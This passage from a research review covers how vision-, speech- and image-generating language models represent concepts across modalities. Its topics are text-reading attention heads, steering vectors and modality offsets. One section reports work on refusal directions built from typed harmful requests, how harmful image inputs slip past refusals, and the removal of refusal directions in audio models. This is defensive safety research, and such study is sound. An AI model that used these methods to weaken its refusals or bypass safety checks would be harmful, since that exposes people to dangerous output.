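Huangfu and colleagues used nearly the same attention rule and reached the opposite conclusion, that reading text in an image reuses the heads that copy typed text. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 12 of the 13 heads that passed their threshold for reading running text were also among the model's 31 retrieval heads. Yet the Jaccard index for these two sets is 12/32, or 0.375, close to the figure that Baek and colleagues took as evidence of distinct heads. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of overlap measure, because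 the Jaccard index is low whenever one set is much larger than the other, even if the larger set contains almost all of the smaller one.

Switching heads off gives better evidence that text-reading heads and retrieval heads overlap in function. When Huangfu and colleagues switched off Qwen2-VL-2B's top 20 retrieval heads, its transcription error rose from 0.11 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching off the top 20 text-reading heads lowered its recall of facts hidden in typed documents from 91% to 36%. The link was weaker in Qwen3-VL-2B, where switching off 27 text-reading heads lowered recall only from 100% to 97%.

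Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found overlap when they compared six models in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*. They ranked heads by how much attention each carried from a question to the evidence that answers it, then took the top 5% for each kind of evidence. The top heads for a typed sentence and for the same sentence drawn as an image shared 79% of their heads on average, while those for typed text and for pictures shared 51%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 of the 58 top heads for typed text were already top heads in the text-only model Qwen3-8B. The vision-language model apparently reads images largely with heads that its language model already used to find typed text.

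Training a model to transcribe documents doesn't seem to create new heads for that task either. Huangfu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B on 12,000 examples of text, tables and formulas, and ranked the heads before and after. For each kind of content, 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads were the same in both rankings.

They also tested three models that other developers had built for transcription. The table shows what happened when they switched off each model's top 20 heads for the task, or 20 random heads from the same layers. Lower text errors and higher table scores are better.

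| Model | Text error, all heads on | Top 20 off | Random 20 off | Table score, all heads on | Top 20 off | Random 20 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR | 0.033 | 0.337 | 0.086 | 0.964 | 0.061 | 0.932 |
| MinerU2.5 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.026 | 0.977 | 0.512 | 0.862 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.021 | 0.621 | 0.023 | 0.978 | 0.111 | 0.950 |

MinerU2.5 still transcribed running text well without its top heads, so other parts of the model can evidently do most of the transcription. With the top 20 heads turned off, it wrote "twelve" for "eleven" in one example and "Allowed" for "Forbidden" in another. These substitutes are close to the original words in meaning or topic but not in spelling. Two examples aren't enough to tell whether the model guessed them from the surrounding text or whether some information about the word's meaning reached the output by another route.

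### Heads that output the written word

Feucht and colleagues chose heads by their output. They placed random English words on ImageNet photographs and asked four models (Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-7B and Llava-Next-34B) to transcribe the words. The models got 80% to 93% of them right.

Just before a model wrote its answer, the researchers took each head's output and multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word probabilities. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which words a vector would make most likely if the model stopped computing there. A head's score was the average probability that its output alone gave to the written word. The researchers did not consider where a head attends when scoring it.

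The high-scoring heads were mostly in the late layers. To test whether the models depended on them, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over 1,000 examples. Replacing the top 10% of heads (115 of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B) destroyed all four models' ability to transcribe the words. Replacing the same number of random late-layer heads did less damage, so the loss wasn't just caused by disturbing the end of the network.

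Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 93% of the words on photographs but, oddly, only 5% of those on plain white backgrounds. The white background can't be the only cause, because in the study by Sun and colleagues the same model transcribed whole questions in black on white well enough to answer them. Researchers who use a single word on a blank image as their rendered text should first check that the model can read it.

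### Pointing the heads at a bird's wing

Feucht and colleagues unexpectedly found that the same heads also name objects when forced to attend to parts of a picture without writing. Given a photograph of a bird with the word "bike" on it, Qwen3-VL-8B normally transcribed the word. It output "feathers" when they directed the top 10% of heads to a patch of the bird's wing, and "branch" when they directed them to a branch.

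The heads also attend to objects without being forced to. In a cartoon frame with a subtitle, the two highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to the subtitle when the model was asked for a transcription, to a mouse when it was asked which animal was in the picture, and to a lifebelt when it was asked for its colour.

Feucht and colleagues therefore call them "verbalization heads". The heads' ability to name objects is less surprising given the selection rule, which favors heads that add a word to the output. A head that can do this for any content would score as well as one that handles only writing. Images of written words are convenient for finding such heads because each has one correct answer, whereas a picture of a bird could yield "bird", "animal" or "feathers".

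### Reading names directly from image tokens

To read every patch of a picture without redirecting the heads each time, the researchers combined the heads into one matrix. In each head, a value matrix V selects what to take from a token and an output matrix O converts it into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The product OV gives what the head would add if it attended only to that token. They summed these products over the selected heads:

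L = sum of OV over the top 10% of heads

Multiplying an activation h by L and applying the logit lens to the result gives a probability for each word. This treats all the heads, whatever their layer, as if they attended to the same token at once. The method worked even on activations at the input to the language model, where a patch of sky could give "cloud".

They tested the method on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. For each object whose name is a single token, they compared up to 512 photographs containing the object with an equal number without it. They scored each photograph by the name's highest probability across the image tokens. The AUROC was close to 1 across the layers.

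This amounts to a transfer test, because the researchers chose the heads using rendered words, took the vector for each name from the model's vocabulary, and didn't fit anything on labelled photographs. But the result also supports the internal-naming explanation of transfer between text and photographs. The image tokens already contain something close to the object's name when they enter the language model, so a probe fitted on typed names could respond to that.

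The high AUROC also does not show that object names depend on these heads in particular. A matrix built from all the heads reached high AUROCs too, although it gave the names lower probabilities. In the Qwen models, the ordinary logit lens could also distinguish many of the photographs.

The method was also much worse at locating objects than at detecting them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the patches it marked scored 0.190 out of 1 for overlap with the true object, compared with 0.161 for the ordinary logit lens and 0.167 for random heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some tokens hold information about the whole image, which would make names appear in the wrong places. Scene context may have helped detection, since an oven is likely in a kitchen.

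### Replacing an ant with an iPod

Detection only reads the activations, so Feucht and colleagues also edited them. They ran L approximately in reverse, to find the vector v that it would turn into a given word. At every layer and image token, they removed the old concept and added a new one:

h' = h − λv(old) + αλv(new)

Here λ is the amount of the old concept in the activation, and α sets how strongly to add the new one. If λ is 0.5 and α is 4, the edit removes half of the "ant" vector and adds twice the "iPod" vector. If the token contains no trace of the "ant" concept, λ is near zero and the edit does almost nothing.

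After this edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described a photograph of an ant as an iPod resting on a green stem, with a glossy reddish-brown finish. Qwen3-VL-8B described a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a classic car, apparently because the edit had left the wheels and number plate in place.

For a broader test, the researchers replaced the main concept in 256 ImageNet photographs with a random one. Another model, o4-mini, rated the captions from 0 to 10 on how prominent the new and old concepts each were, how similar the rest of the caption remained, and how coherent it was. By these ratings, the edits replaced concepts more effectively than edits with the vocabulary vectors alone, without greatly damaging the rest of the caption. They worked best with α above 1, but in a trial on 100 photographs, an α of 10 changed too much of the rest of the caption.

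The edits are good evidence that the models use these directions when they describe photographs. They are weaker evidence about the heads, because every later component receives the edited activations and could pass the new concept on to the caption.

### The missing test

The decisive test would be to remove the heads and have the model name objects in photographs that contain no writing. Feucht and colleagues don't report that test. Their closest result is in the appendix, where they removed the heads from Qwen3-VL-2B and tested it on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Accuracy didn't change on yes-or-no questions or on questions answered with a number. On other questions, such as what type of food a picture shows, it fell slightly more than when they removed random heads.

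If the model could name things only through these heads, its accuracy on the last group should have collapsed, as its transcription did, so it probably has other ways to name them. But that group mixes objects with colours, places and sometimes written words, so the average could hide a larger loss in naming. The object-presence questions that Huangfu and colleagues used don't test naming either, because they supply the name.

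A naming test done after removing these heads would need two extra checks. The model should still be able to write "dog" in answer to a typed question, since the removal might prevent it from producing the word. It should also be able to match two photographs of dogs without naming them. A model that passes both checks but can't name the animal in a photograph has kept the concept and lost the step that puts the picture into words.

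Heads that name objects may already be known in other models. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 to list the objects in photographs. They found that a very small set of heads accounted for most of the effect, and that these were largely different from the heads most important for giving an object's position. They didn't test reading. Scoring the same heads on written words would show whether reading and naming share them.

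### Finding the text and putting it into words

There is also evidence that reading is separable from other visual abilities, which may seem hard to reconcile with these shared heads. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, removing text-reading directions left counting intact in Qwen3-VL-4B, and switching off 93 heads chosen by attention lowered reading accuracy by only 8.2 points. Feucht and colleagues destroyed reading in Qwen3-VL-8B by removing a similar number of heads, 115. The two studies used different models, tasks and methods of removal. They also removed heads from different layers. The 93 were clustered in layers 17 to 24 of 36, while the heads chosen by output were mostly in late layers.

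The simplest explanation is that the two selection rules pick out different stages. Heads chosen by attention help locate the text and carry its content forward, and heads chosen by output turn image content of any kind into words. Removing written content in the middle layers would then leave the late heads with no text to transcribe, but they could still name a pictured object such as a dog.

The best evidence for separate stages comes from Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as which letter was inside the star. By copying activations from a run with a different strip and question, they identified what each group of heads contributed:

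- Binding heads, in layers 15 to 21, match the shape in the question to a panel. Copying the outputs of 16 of them made the model answer with the letter at the other run's location 85.9% of the time.
- Relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry that location to the position where the model writes its answer.
- Gaze heads, in layers 19 to 34, use the location to fetch the panel's content. When 32 of them took their content from the other image, the model gave that image's letter 93.7% of the time.

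The researchers then asked the model about coloured shapes in four languages to test whether gaze heads fetch a word or something more general. Into each run, they copied the gaze heads' outputs from another run with a different picture and language. The model named the other picture's shape 82.0% of the time, always in the language of its own question. A separate group, the language heads, controlled the language. So the gaze heads seem to deliver a concept, which later components turn into a word. The "feathers" that Feucht and colleagues read from a wing could likewise be a concept close to that word in the model's vocabulary.

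The stages share some heads. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, had earlier selected 100 heads in the same model whose attention followed the part of the picture that a question asked about. Feucht and colleagues found 29 of these among their own 115, compared with about 10 expected by chance. When Gandikota and colleagues repeated their search with shapes or drawn objects instead of letters, they found partly different heads, so written words and objects probably share only part of the route.

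Their work also suggests why switching off heads chosen by attention can have so little effect. When they blocked the gaze heads from the image, the model still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time, because tokens between the shape's name and the answer had also received information from it. When they blocked both routes, this fell to 2.6%. Other routes may also explain why the substituted character never became the model's answer in the character-swapping test by Huangfu and colleagues.

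No one seems to have tested both sets of heads in one model on transcription and object naming, which would be the most direct check of the two-stage explanation. CLIP can't be used for this test because its image encoder doesn't output words. That may also be why researchers could switch off its text-reading heads with so little effect on how well it recognizes photographs.

Researchers testing whether a model recognises dogs without reading should remove the heads or directions that carry written content and leave the late, word-producing heads in place. If they remove the late heads and the model stops saying "dog", they can't tell whether it has lost the concept or only the ability to name it.

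## Moving steering vectors between text and pictures

The vision-language models discussed so far can describe a picture of a happy person but can't produce one. Some newer models generate both text and pictures with the same weights. Researchers can make a steering vector from sentences and add it while such a model generates a picture, or make one from pictures and add it while the model generates text. If a vector made from sentences about happiness produces happier pictures, the direction affects both kinds of output, which a probe can't show.

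Zeng and colleagues tried moving steering vectors in both directions between text and pictures in UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). All three models produce text tokens and image tokens by predicting the next token in a sequence. UniAR's image tokens come from an image encoder that its developers had already matched to language, while the other two models use image tokens meant for reconstructing pixels.

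### One hundred pairs for each concept

The researchers chose eight concepts, each with two poles: emotion (happy or sad), age, cleanness, chaos, size, distance, left-right position and colour. For the text vectors, they put 100 subjects into a template, which gave pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For the picture vectors, they generated 100 scenes and edited each one twice, once towards each pole, telling the editing model to change nothing else. They inspected all the edited pairs and redid the few that had failed.

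They then added each vector to a group of early, middle or late layers, at several strengths and in both directions. They used 20 neutral scenes for each concept. The model either drew the scene or wrote about a day in the city, and the text had to include the scene's subject, such as a parked car.

Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared each steered output with the unsteered one without knowing which was which. It chose the one that showed more of one pole, such as happiness, and a tie counted as a failure. Three people also judged 320 separate pairs. Gemini agreed with their majority at a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for averages over many outputs, but not for small differences between them.

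### Measuring how much transfers

For each concept, the researchers plotted the success rate against the steering strength and took the area under the curve, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This steering score is roughly the average success rate over the strengths, and has nothing to do with AUROC. They then divided the score of the transferred vector by the score of the vector made in the same modality as the output:

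recovery on pictures = score of text vector on pictures / score of picture vector on pictures

Recovery on text is the picture vectors' score on text divided by the text vectors' score. In one test, the text vectors averaged 0.56 over six concepts and the picture vectors averaged 0.47, so the picture vectors recovered 0.47 / 0.56 = 0.84 of the effect.

The table gives the average recovery over the three models and three groups of layers, starting with the concepts whose picture vectors worked best on text.

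| Concept | Text vector on pictures | Picture vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Distance | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left-right position | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 1.04 | 0.68 |

The means are higher than the averages of the eight rows because the researchers left out cases where even the vector from the same modality barely worked, including most of the left-right cases.

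A recovery above 1 can reflect poor picture vectors rather than good text vectors. At the middle layers, picture vectors scored 0.83 on pictures in UniAR, but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Text vectors recovered 0.84 of that effect in UniAR, 1.23 in Emu3.5 and 1.29 in Liquid. Multiplying these averages gives text vectors a score of roughly 0.70 in UniAR and 0.55 in the other two, so they changed pictures most successfully in UniAR, even though its recovery was the lowest.

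Some of the picture vectors were also unstable. When the researchers split the pairs for a concept into random halves and made a vector from each, the two vectors nearly always had a cosine of at least 0.91. For emotion and left-right position in Emu3.5 and Liquid, the cosines for the picture vectors were only 0.45 to 0.84.

Recovery also doesn't account for differences in strength. The researchers tested each kind of vector up to the strength where outputs began to break down, which on pictures was higher for text vectors. The maximum was 15 for text vectors and 10 for picture vectors in UniAR, and 5 and 1.5 in Emu3.5. A recovery of 1 therefore means that a text vector works as well over its own range of strengths as a picture vector does over its range, but the text vector may have to be applied several times as strongly.

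The result for size is weaker than it appears from the figure of 1.12. In UniAR, where the picture vectors are reliable, the text vector recovered only 0.61 to 0.81 of the effect on pictures. A second measure compared each steered picture with versions of the unsteered one edited towards "small" and "large", and by this measure the text vector for size didn't move UniAR's pictures at all. When picture vectors steered text, recovery for size didn't exceed 0.50 in any model. One possible reason is that an enlarged object fills more of the frame, so a vector averaged over all image tokens may capture how full the picture is.

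Emotion has the most even averages, but the individual results behind them also vary widely. Recovery on text ranged from 0.48 at Liquid's early layers to 1.59 at Emu3.5's late layers.

### The word at the end of each sentence

All the typed sentences end in the concept word, and the researchers took the activation at that word. The text vector for emotion may therefore be little more than the difference between the words "happy" and "sad". These models learned to generate pictures from text, so adding the vector during generation may work much like adding "happy" to the prompt. The model could respond to the vector without having any internal state that also occurs when it processes a picture of somebody smiling.

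Picture vectors are less open to this objection because the edited pictures don't spell out the concept. Their effect on text is therefore better evidence of a shared concept, although it is the weaker of the two effects. The model may still name the concept internally. Feucht and colleagues could read object names directly from the image tokens of vision-language models, so a picture vector may also contain the concept's name.

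Zeng and colleagues also made some vectors in UniAR from sentences that never name the concept. One came from English sentences and their French translations, such as "I love apples" and "J'adore des pommes". It gave houses mansard roofs, turned parked cars into vintage ones and filled posters with French-looking words that don't exist. Another came from pairs like "I gotta go" and "I need to go", and steering toward the formal end put people in suits. Because the sentences didn't include the words "French" or "formal", a vector for the concept's name can't fully explain these results. But French words occur near descriptions of French streets, and the researchers judged these pictures by eye rather than scoring them.

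In the other direction, they made a vector from sharp pictures and pixelated copies. Adding it made UniAR's descriptions shorter and vaguer. In one example, the description shrank from 65 words to 36, mentioned a "blurry view of the city" and expressed uncertainty about what it was doing. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, left answers at 57 to 73 words, so the shortening wasn't just damage from steering.

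A vector for camera height had a much smaller effect. It reliably moved the camera in pictures but hardly changed what the model wrote. When the model had to complete "The shot was taken from", the vector raised the probability of "below" relative to "above" from 15% to 89%, but neither word became the most likely next word.

### A contrary result

According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li (2026) found in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* that text vectors worked well on pictures but picture vectors had little effect on text, even in models that generate text and image tokens in one sequence. But Wang and Li worked mostly with BAGEL, which has separate weights for language and for image generation. They also made both kinds of vector from short typed inputs and tested them on questions with fixed answers, which leave less room for a change of mood or style than a free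 description.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, picture vectors had only 0.37 to 0.59 of the text vectors' effect on text at the early and middle layers, and came close to the full effect only at the late ones. UniAR was the exception, at 0.74 to 0.96. Its image encoder had already learned to match language, so some of the agreement between its text and picture vectors may come from that encoder rather than from generating text and pictures with the same weights.

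### Separate regions, similar directions

In UniAR, happy pictures and happy sentences have clearly different activations, so similar activations can't explain why a steering vector would transfer between them. At the middle layers, the average happy picture is 53 times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. Yet the happy-minus-sad vectors from pictures and from sentences have a cosine of 0.47, far higher than random directions would have.

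Both facts follow if an activation contains a large part that depends on the modality and a smaller part that depends on the concept. The large part, called the modality offset, is the same for happy and sad pictures, so it cancels when researchers subtract the activations for one from those for the other.

In the two-number model from the start, for example, dog sentences average (4, 5), cat sentences (1, 1), dog photographs (9, 3) and cat photographs (7, 1). The dog photographs are closer to the cat photographs (a distance of 2.8) than to the dog sentences (5.4). But the dog-minus-cat differences, (3, 4) for sentences and (2, 2) for photographs, point in nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.99).

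The midpoint of the sentences is (2.5, 3) and that of the photographs is (8, 2), so the offset is (5.5, −1). Before the offset is removed, the probe fitted on typed text scores the dog photographs 7.8 and the cat photographs 5.0. Both scores are above its threshold of 3.9, so it classifies both as dogs. Subtracting the offset from the photographs moves the dogs to (3.5, 4) and the cats to (1.5, 2), and the probe then scores them 5.3 and 2.5, on the correct sides of the threshold. The gap between the scores is still 2.8. Removing a constant offset can therefore make a probe's threshold work for photographs, but it can't change the order in which the probe ranks them, so the AUROC stays the same.

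Researchers can estimate the offset well only if the two sets of examples have similar content. If most of the sentences were about dogs and most of the photographs showed cats, the difference between the midpoints would include part of the dog direction, and subtracting that difference would remove some of what the probe is meant to detect.

However, vectors can transfer without a high cosine. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and picture vectors for distance have a cosine of 0.03, about the same as for random vectors, but they still recovered 0.85 of the effect on pictures and 0.96 on text. The two vectors for size have a cosine of −0.02, and Emu3.5's text and picture vectors are nearly at right angles for every concept except colour. Across all three models, excluding left-right position, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was only 0.38.

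So two nearly unrelated directions can both make an object look closer. If steering works, a direction from one modality can produce the concept in the other, but the model may normally represent the concept there along a different direction. To test this, researchers would have to remove the text direction and check whether the model still draws or recognises the concept.

### Text vectors in models that only read pictures

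Most vision-language models produce only text, so researchers can't test a steering vector on generated pictures. They can instead add the vector to the image tokens and check whether the model answers differently. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses vectors made in the text-only language models that three vision-language models were built from. Those text-only models had never processed a picture.

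In their simplest test, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange square and added a vector for "red" to its image tokens at layer 20. As they raised the strength, the model's most probable colour changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. This doesn't show that the model's perception changed. A vector that simply made the model say "red" might have skipped orange, but orange is also a likely intermediate answer when the words "yellow" and "red" both influence the output.

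They then tried to improve answers about spatial relations. They averaged the activations at spatial words in typed sentences and subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences. The table shows accuracy in per cent when they added the resulting vector to different tokens.

| Model | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Best prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
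| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

Most of the gain came from steering the typed question, which isn't transfer to pictures. When only the image tokens were steered, two models improved by about 3 points and one got slightly worse. The scores are all multiples of 1/150, so there were probably 150 questions, and a gain of 2.7 points would be four more correct answers. On counting questions, the same method improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

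These vectors also represent a whole topic. A vector for spatial language may increase a model's attention to where things are without containing a separate direction for "left" that applies to pictures. Left-right steering failed in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which is a reason not to assume that such a direction exists.

A steering vector from a language model still works after the model has been trained on pictures, possibly because this training changes the representation of typed text very little. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) gave language models and their picture-trained versions typed code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, and asked how many of each shape there were. The picture-trained versions did no better than the originals, and probes found no more visual structure in their activations. When given the drawing itself, the picture-trained versions did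 much better. Training seems to have taught them to use image tokens without making their representation of text more visual.

### Typed danger and pictured danger

Safety researchers want this kind of transfer because harmful typed requests are much easier to collect than harmful pictures. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction by taking a model's average activation for malicious typed requests that it refused and subtracting its average for harmless ones that it answered. They then asked the model to caption safe and unsafe pictures. Their first version of steering amplified the part of each activation along the refusal direction.

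In most layers, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the text direction already carried some information about pictures. But it was hard to use because the modality offset pointed partly towards refusal, so steering pushed the models towards refusing every picture. At one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe pictures.

The researchers estimated the offset from randomly coloured images, which have no safe or unsafe content, and subtracted it, a step called centring. In the improved method, they steered only the pictures that still leaned towards refusal. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for the full method with and without centring. Without steering, all three models refused fewer than 1% of safe pictures.

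| Model | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, centred | Unsafe, not centred | Safe, centred | Safe, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 63.9 |

With centring, a steering vector derived from typed requests alone made Molmo2 refuse most of the unsafe pictures and few of the safe ones. The model refused almost everything without centring.

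D'Incà and colleagues also report that the direction barely separated safe from unsafe pictures before centring but separated them clearly afterwards. They measured separation as a difference in average cosine, which depends on the length of each activation. A large offset makes every activation long and so shrinks the differences between cosines. If they had used the dot product, as a linear probe does, centring would have shifted every score by the same amount and left the separation unchanged. The low figure before centring is therefore weak evidence that a typed-text probe couldn't have ranked the pictures.

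The offset may do more harm than just shifting a threshold. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated it from typed requests and versions of the same requests in other modalities, then sorted harmful inputs by how far each lay along it. For inputs further along the offset, the refusal direction separated the requests a model refused from those it answered less clearly, and the model complied more often. Image-only inputs had moved furthest.

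This could be because a model that can't make out a harmful request in an image is less likely to refuse it. So the researchers also subtracted part of the offset while the models ran. They had first removed the offset's component along the refusal direction, so the subtraction couldn't push an activation towards refusal at that layer. The models still refused more harmful requests, because later layers moved those inputs towards refusal, and moved harmless inputs much less.

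A version that adjusted the strength of the subtraction for each input reduced the share of harmful image requests that succeeded from 82.1% to 17.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 83.8% to 48.5% in Qwen3-Omni-30B. Subtracting too much of the offset made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The offset apparently interferes with what the later layers learned from text, but it also contains information that those layers need for pictures.

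### At which layer do text and pictures align?

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* challenges the established view that a picture's activations start to resemble those of text only in the middle layers.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) is the main source of that view. It applies sparse autoencoders trained on text to image tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a few features out of a large dictionary. Large errors in the rebuilt activations and many active features indicate that the image tokens don't resemble text. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same measures to two models. In the one built on Gemma, image tokens came to resemble text only in the late layers, and in the one built on LLaMA they never did. Adding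 a constraint during training made Gemma's image tokens resemble text from the first layer, so alignment doesn't have to come late.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* bases its case for early alignment on the synthesised images described earlier, which were made to match Gemma 3 4B's vectors for typed concepts. GPT-5 was then asked what the images showed. The paper reports that at layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons and half of the activities. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer.

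GPT-5 knew the category when it identified the concepts behind these rates, which made the task easier. Guessing which season an image shows, for example, is right a quarter of the time. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Many of the images also contained written words that described the concept. The researchers didn't count how many, so some of the successes may show that typed text aligns with rendered text rather than with pictures of things.

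In a smaller test in the same study, the researchers compared the typed words "apple" and "orange" with 100 real photographs of each fruit, after subtracting a baseline for each modality. In Gemma's early and late layers, each word was more similar to photographs of its own fruit. In the middle layers, both words were more similar to random noise than to any photograph, and the synthesised images also became unrecognisable. This breakdown did not occur in InternVL3 8B, so it may be specific to Gemma 3.

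*LatentLens* (2026) also supports early alignment, with evidence from 15 models. It compares each image token with activations from full typed sentences and describes the token by the closest matches. Most image tokens had interpretable matches at every layer of every model. The logit lens, which some of the earlier work used, found far fewer, probably because it decodes activations with a matrix meant for the last layer.

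Much of the dispute may come from the modality offset. A sparse autoencoder trained on text has to reconstruct the whole activation, including the offset, so it will reconstruct image tokens poorly even if dogs and cats differ in the same way in both modalities. The tests with synthesised images and fruit subtract a baseline first, which removes most of the offset. Image tokens could therefore lie far from text in the early layers and still have similar concept directions, as pictures and sentences do in UniAR's middle layers.

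The evidence from the best layers for steering is also inconclusive. Zeng and colleagues found that text vectors worked best on pictures at the middle layers of all three models, though the advantage in UniAR was tiny. This fits with *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that training on text and on pictures pulls the weights of such models in conflicting directions mainly in the first and last layers. But picture vectors recovered most of their effect on text at UniAR's early layers and at the late layers of the other two models.

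A more direct test would fit a probe for each of many concepts on typed sentences at every layer, then run the probes on photographs that contain no writing. AUROC would show where the directions agree, since a constant offset can't affect it. Accuracy at the original threshold would show how much the offset still matters.

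## Typed text and speech

Researchers have fitted probes on typed text at every layer and run them unchanged on speech. The same test is still missing for photographs. Speech is an easier case because a recording of a sentence contains the same words as the typed version, although it adds a voice, an accent and a pace, and has no spelling.

### Predicting wrong answers to spoken questions

In *Local or Escalate?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a voice assistant to pass difficult questions to a stronger model instead of starting on a wrong answer. They used MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters that can listen and speak at the same time, and fitted probes to predict from its activations whether it would answer wrongly. Fitting such a probe requires questions on which the model's answers have been marked right or wrong. These are easy to collect for typed questions but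 hard to collect for recorded speech, so the researchers tested whether a probe fitted on typed questions also works on spoken ones.

Researchers presented 600 questions both as typed text and in a synthetic voice. For each layer, they fitted a probe on the typed versions and scored it on the spoken ones. The AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.60 in layers 0 to 8, but rose to between 0.81 and 0.87 from layer 19 of 36 onwards. It rose similarly in MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Qwen2.5-Omni, to 0.80 and 0.83.

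Freeze-Omni never exceeded 0.60. Its developers added speech to a language model without changing that model's weights, so a shared direction may form only when the language model itself is trained on speech. But this is only one model, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

The spoken questions seem to be the same ones the probes were fitted on. A probe with thousands of weights could have learned which of the 600 questions the model fails on, then matched the spoken versions to them. That would require typed and spoken versions of a question to have similar activations, but it would not require a shared direction for failure. A second test is more convincing because it used new questions, in 200 human recordings. The typed-text probe reached 0.760 at layer 22 and 0.800 at layer 25.

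The probe might also detect obscure subjects, which are hard for any model, rather than something specific to this model. He and colleagues checked this only for the probe they deployed, which they had fitted on speech. On four outside sets of questions, that probe reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.532 for a classifier given only the words of each question and 0.722 for GPT-5.4 mini, which was asked to judge whether a small assistant would fail. So the activations contain information that is hard to get from the wording. The probe worked well on confident wrong answers (0.81) but not on slips in multi-step reasoning (0.47), so it probably detects missing knowledge more than failure in general.

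The choice of layer can make a typed-text probe look worse than it is. When the researchers trained probes on other subjects and tested them on typed maths questions, the AUROC was 0.931 at layer 22 but 0.366 at the last layer, where the probe ranked the questions mostly the wrong way round. When they used speech for both training and testing, the AUROC at the last layer was 0.936. Someone who tested transfer from typed text to speech only at the last layer might blame a poor score on the change of form, even though the typed-text probe also fails there on typed text. A transfer table therefore needs scores from probes trained and tested on the same form, at the same layer.

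A threshold chosen for typed questions may still fail on spoken ones, as it can on photographs. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that speech and text activations in deeper layers point in increasingly similar directions but also grow farther apart.

### Steering spoken reasoning with typed problems

A probe that transfers may detect a direction that the model doesn't use. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried steering instead. They compared a model's activations on 100 typed maths problems with and without a short cue to reason step by step. They averaged the differences and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answered spoken maths and science questions. Across four models, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points compared with giving the cue alone. A vector made from the same problems read aloud raised it by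 1.4 points.

Most of the advantage for typed text comes from one model, Audio Flamingo 3, which gained 4.4 points with the text vector and 0.4 with the speech vector. The speech vector did better in Voxtral. Both vectors measure the effect of the same cue and act while the model writes its answer, so they may have little to do with how it represents the question. The experiment also had no random vector for comparison. The gains show that a vector from typed problems can help with spoken ones, but they are weak evidence of a shared concept.

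### Measuring transfer by removing a direction

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, provide a better controlled measurement. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and had a synthetic voice read them all out. They computed one direction in Qwen2.5-Omni's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests when spoken, and another that separates them when typed. Using requests from four categories left out of the fitting, they then measured how much a refusal score, based on the model's first output token, depended on each direction.

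They expressed transfer as a ratio:

transfer to speech = effect of removing text direction / effect of removing speech direction

At a middle layer, the direction fitted on typed text had 99% as much effect on speech as one fitted on speech. The direction fitted on speech had 73% as much effect on typed text as one fitted on typed text. Random directions had almost no effect.

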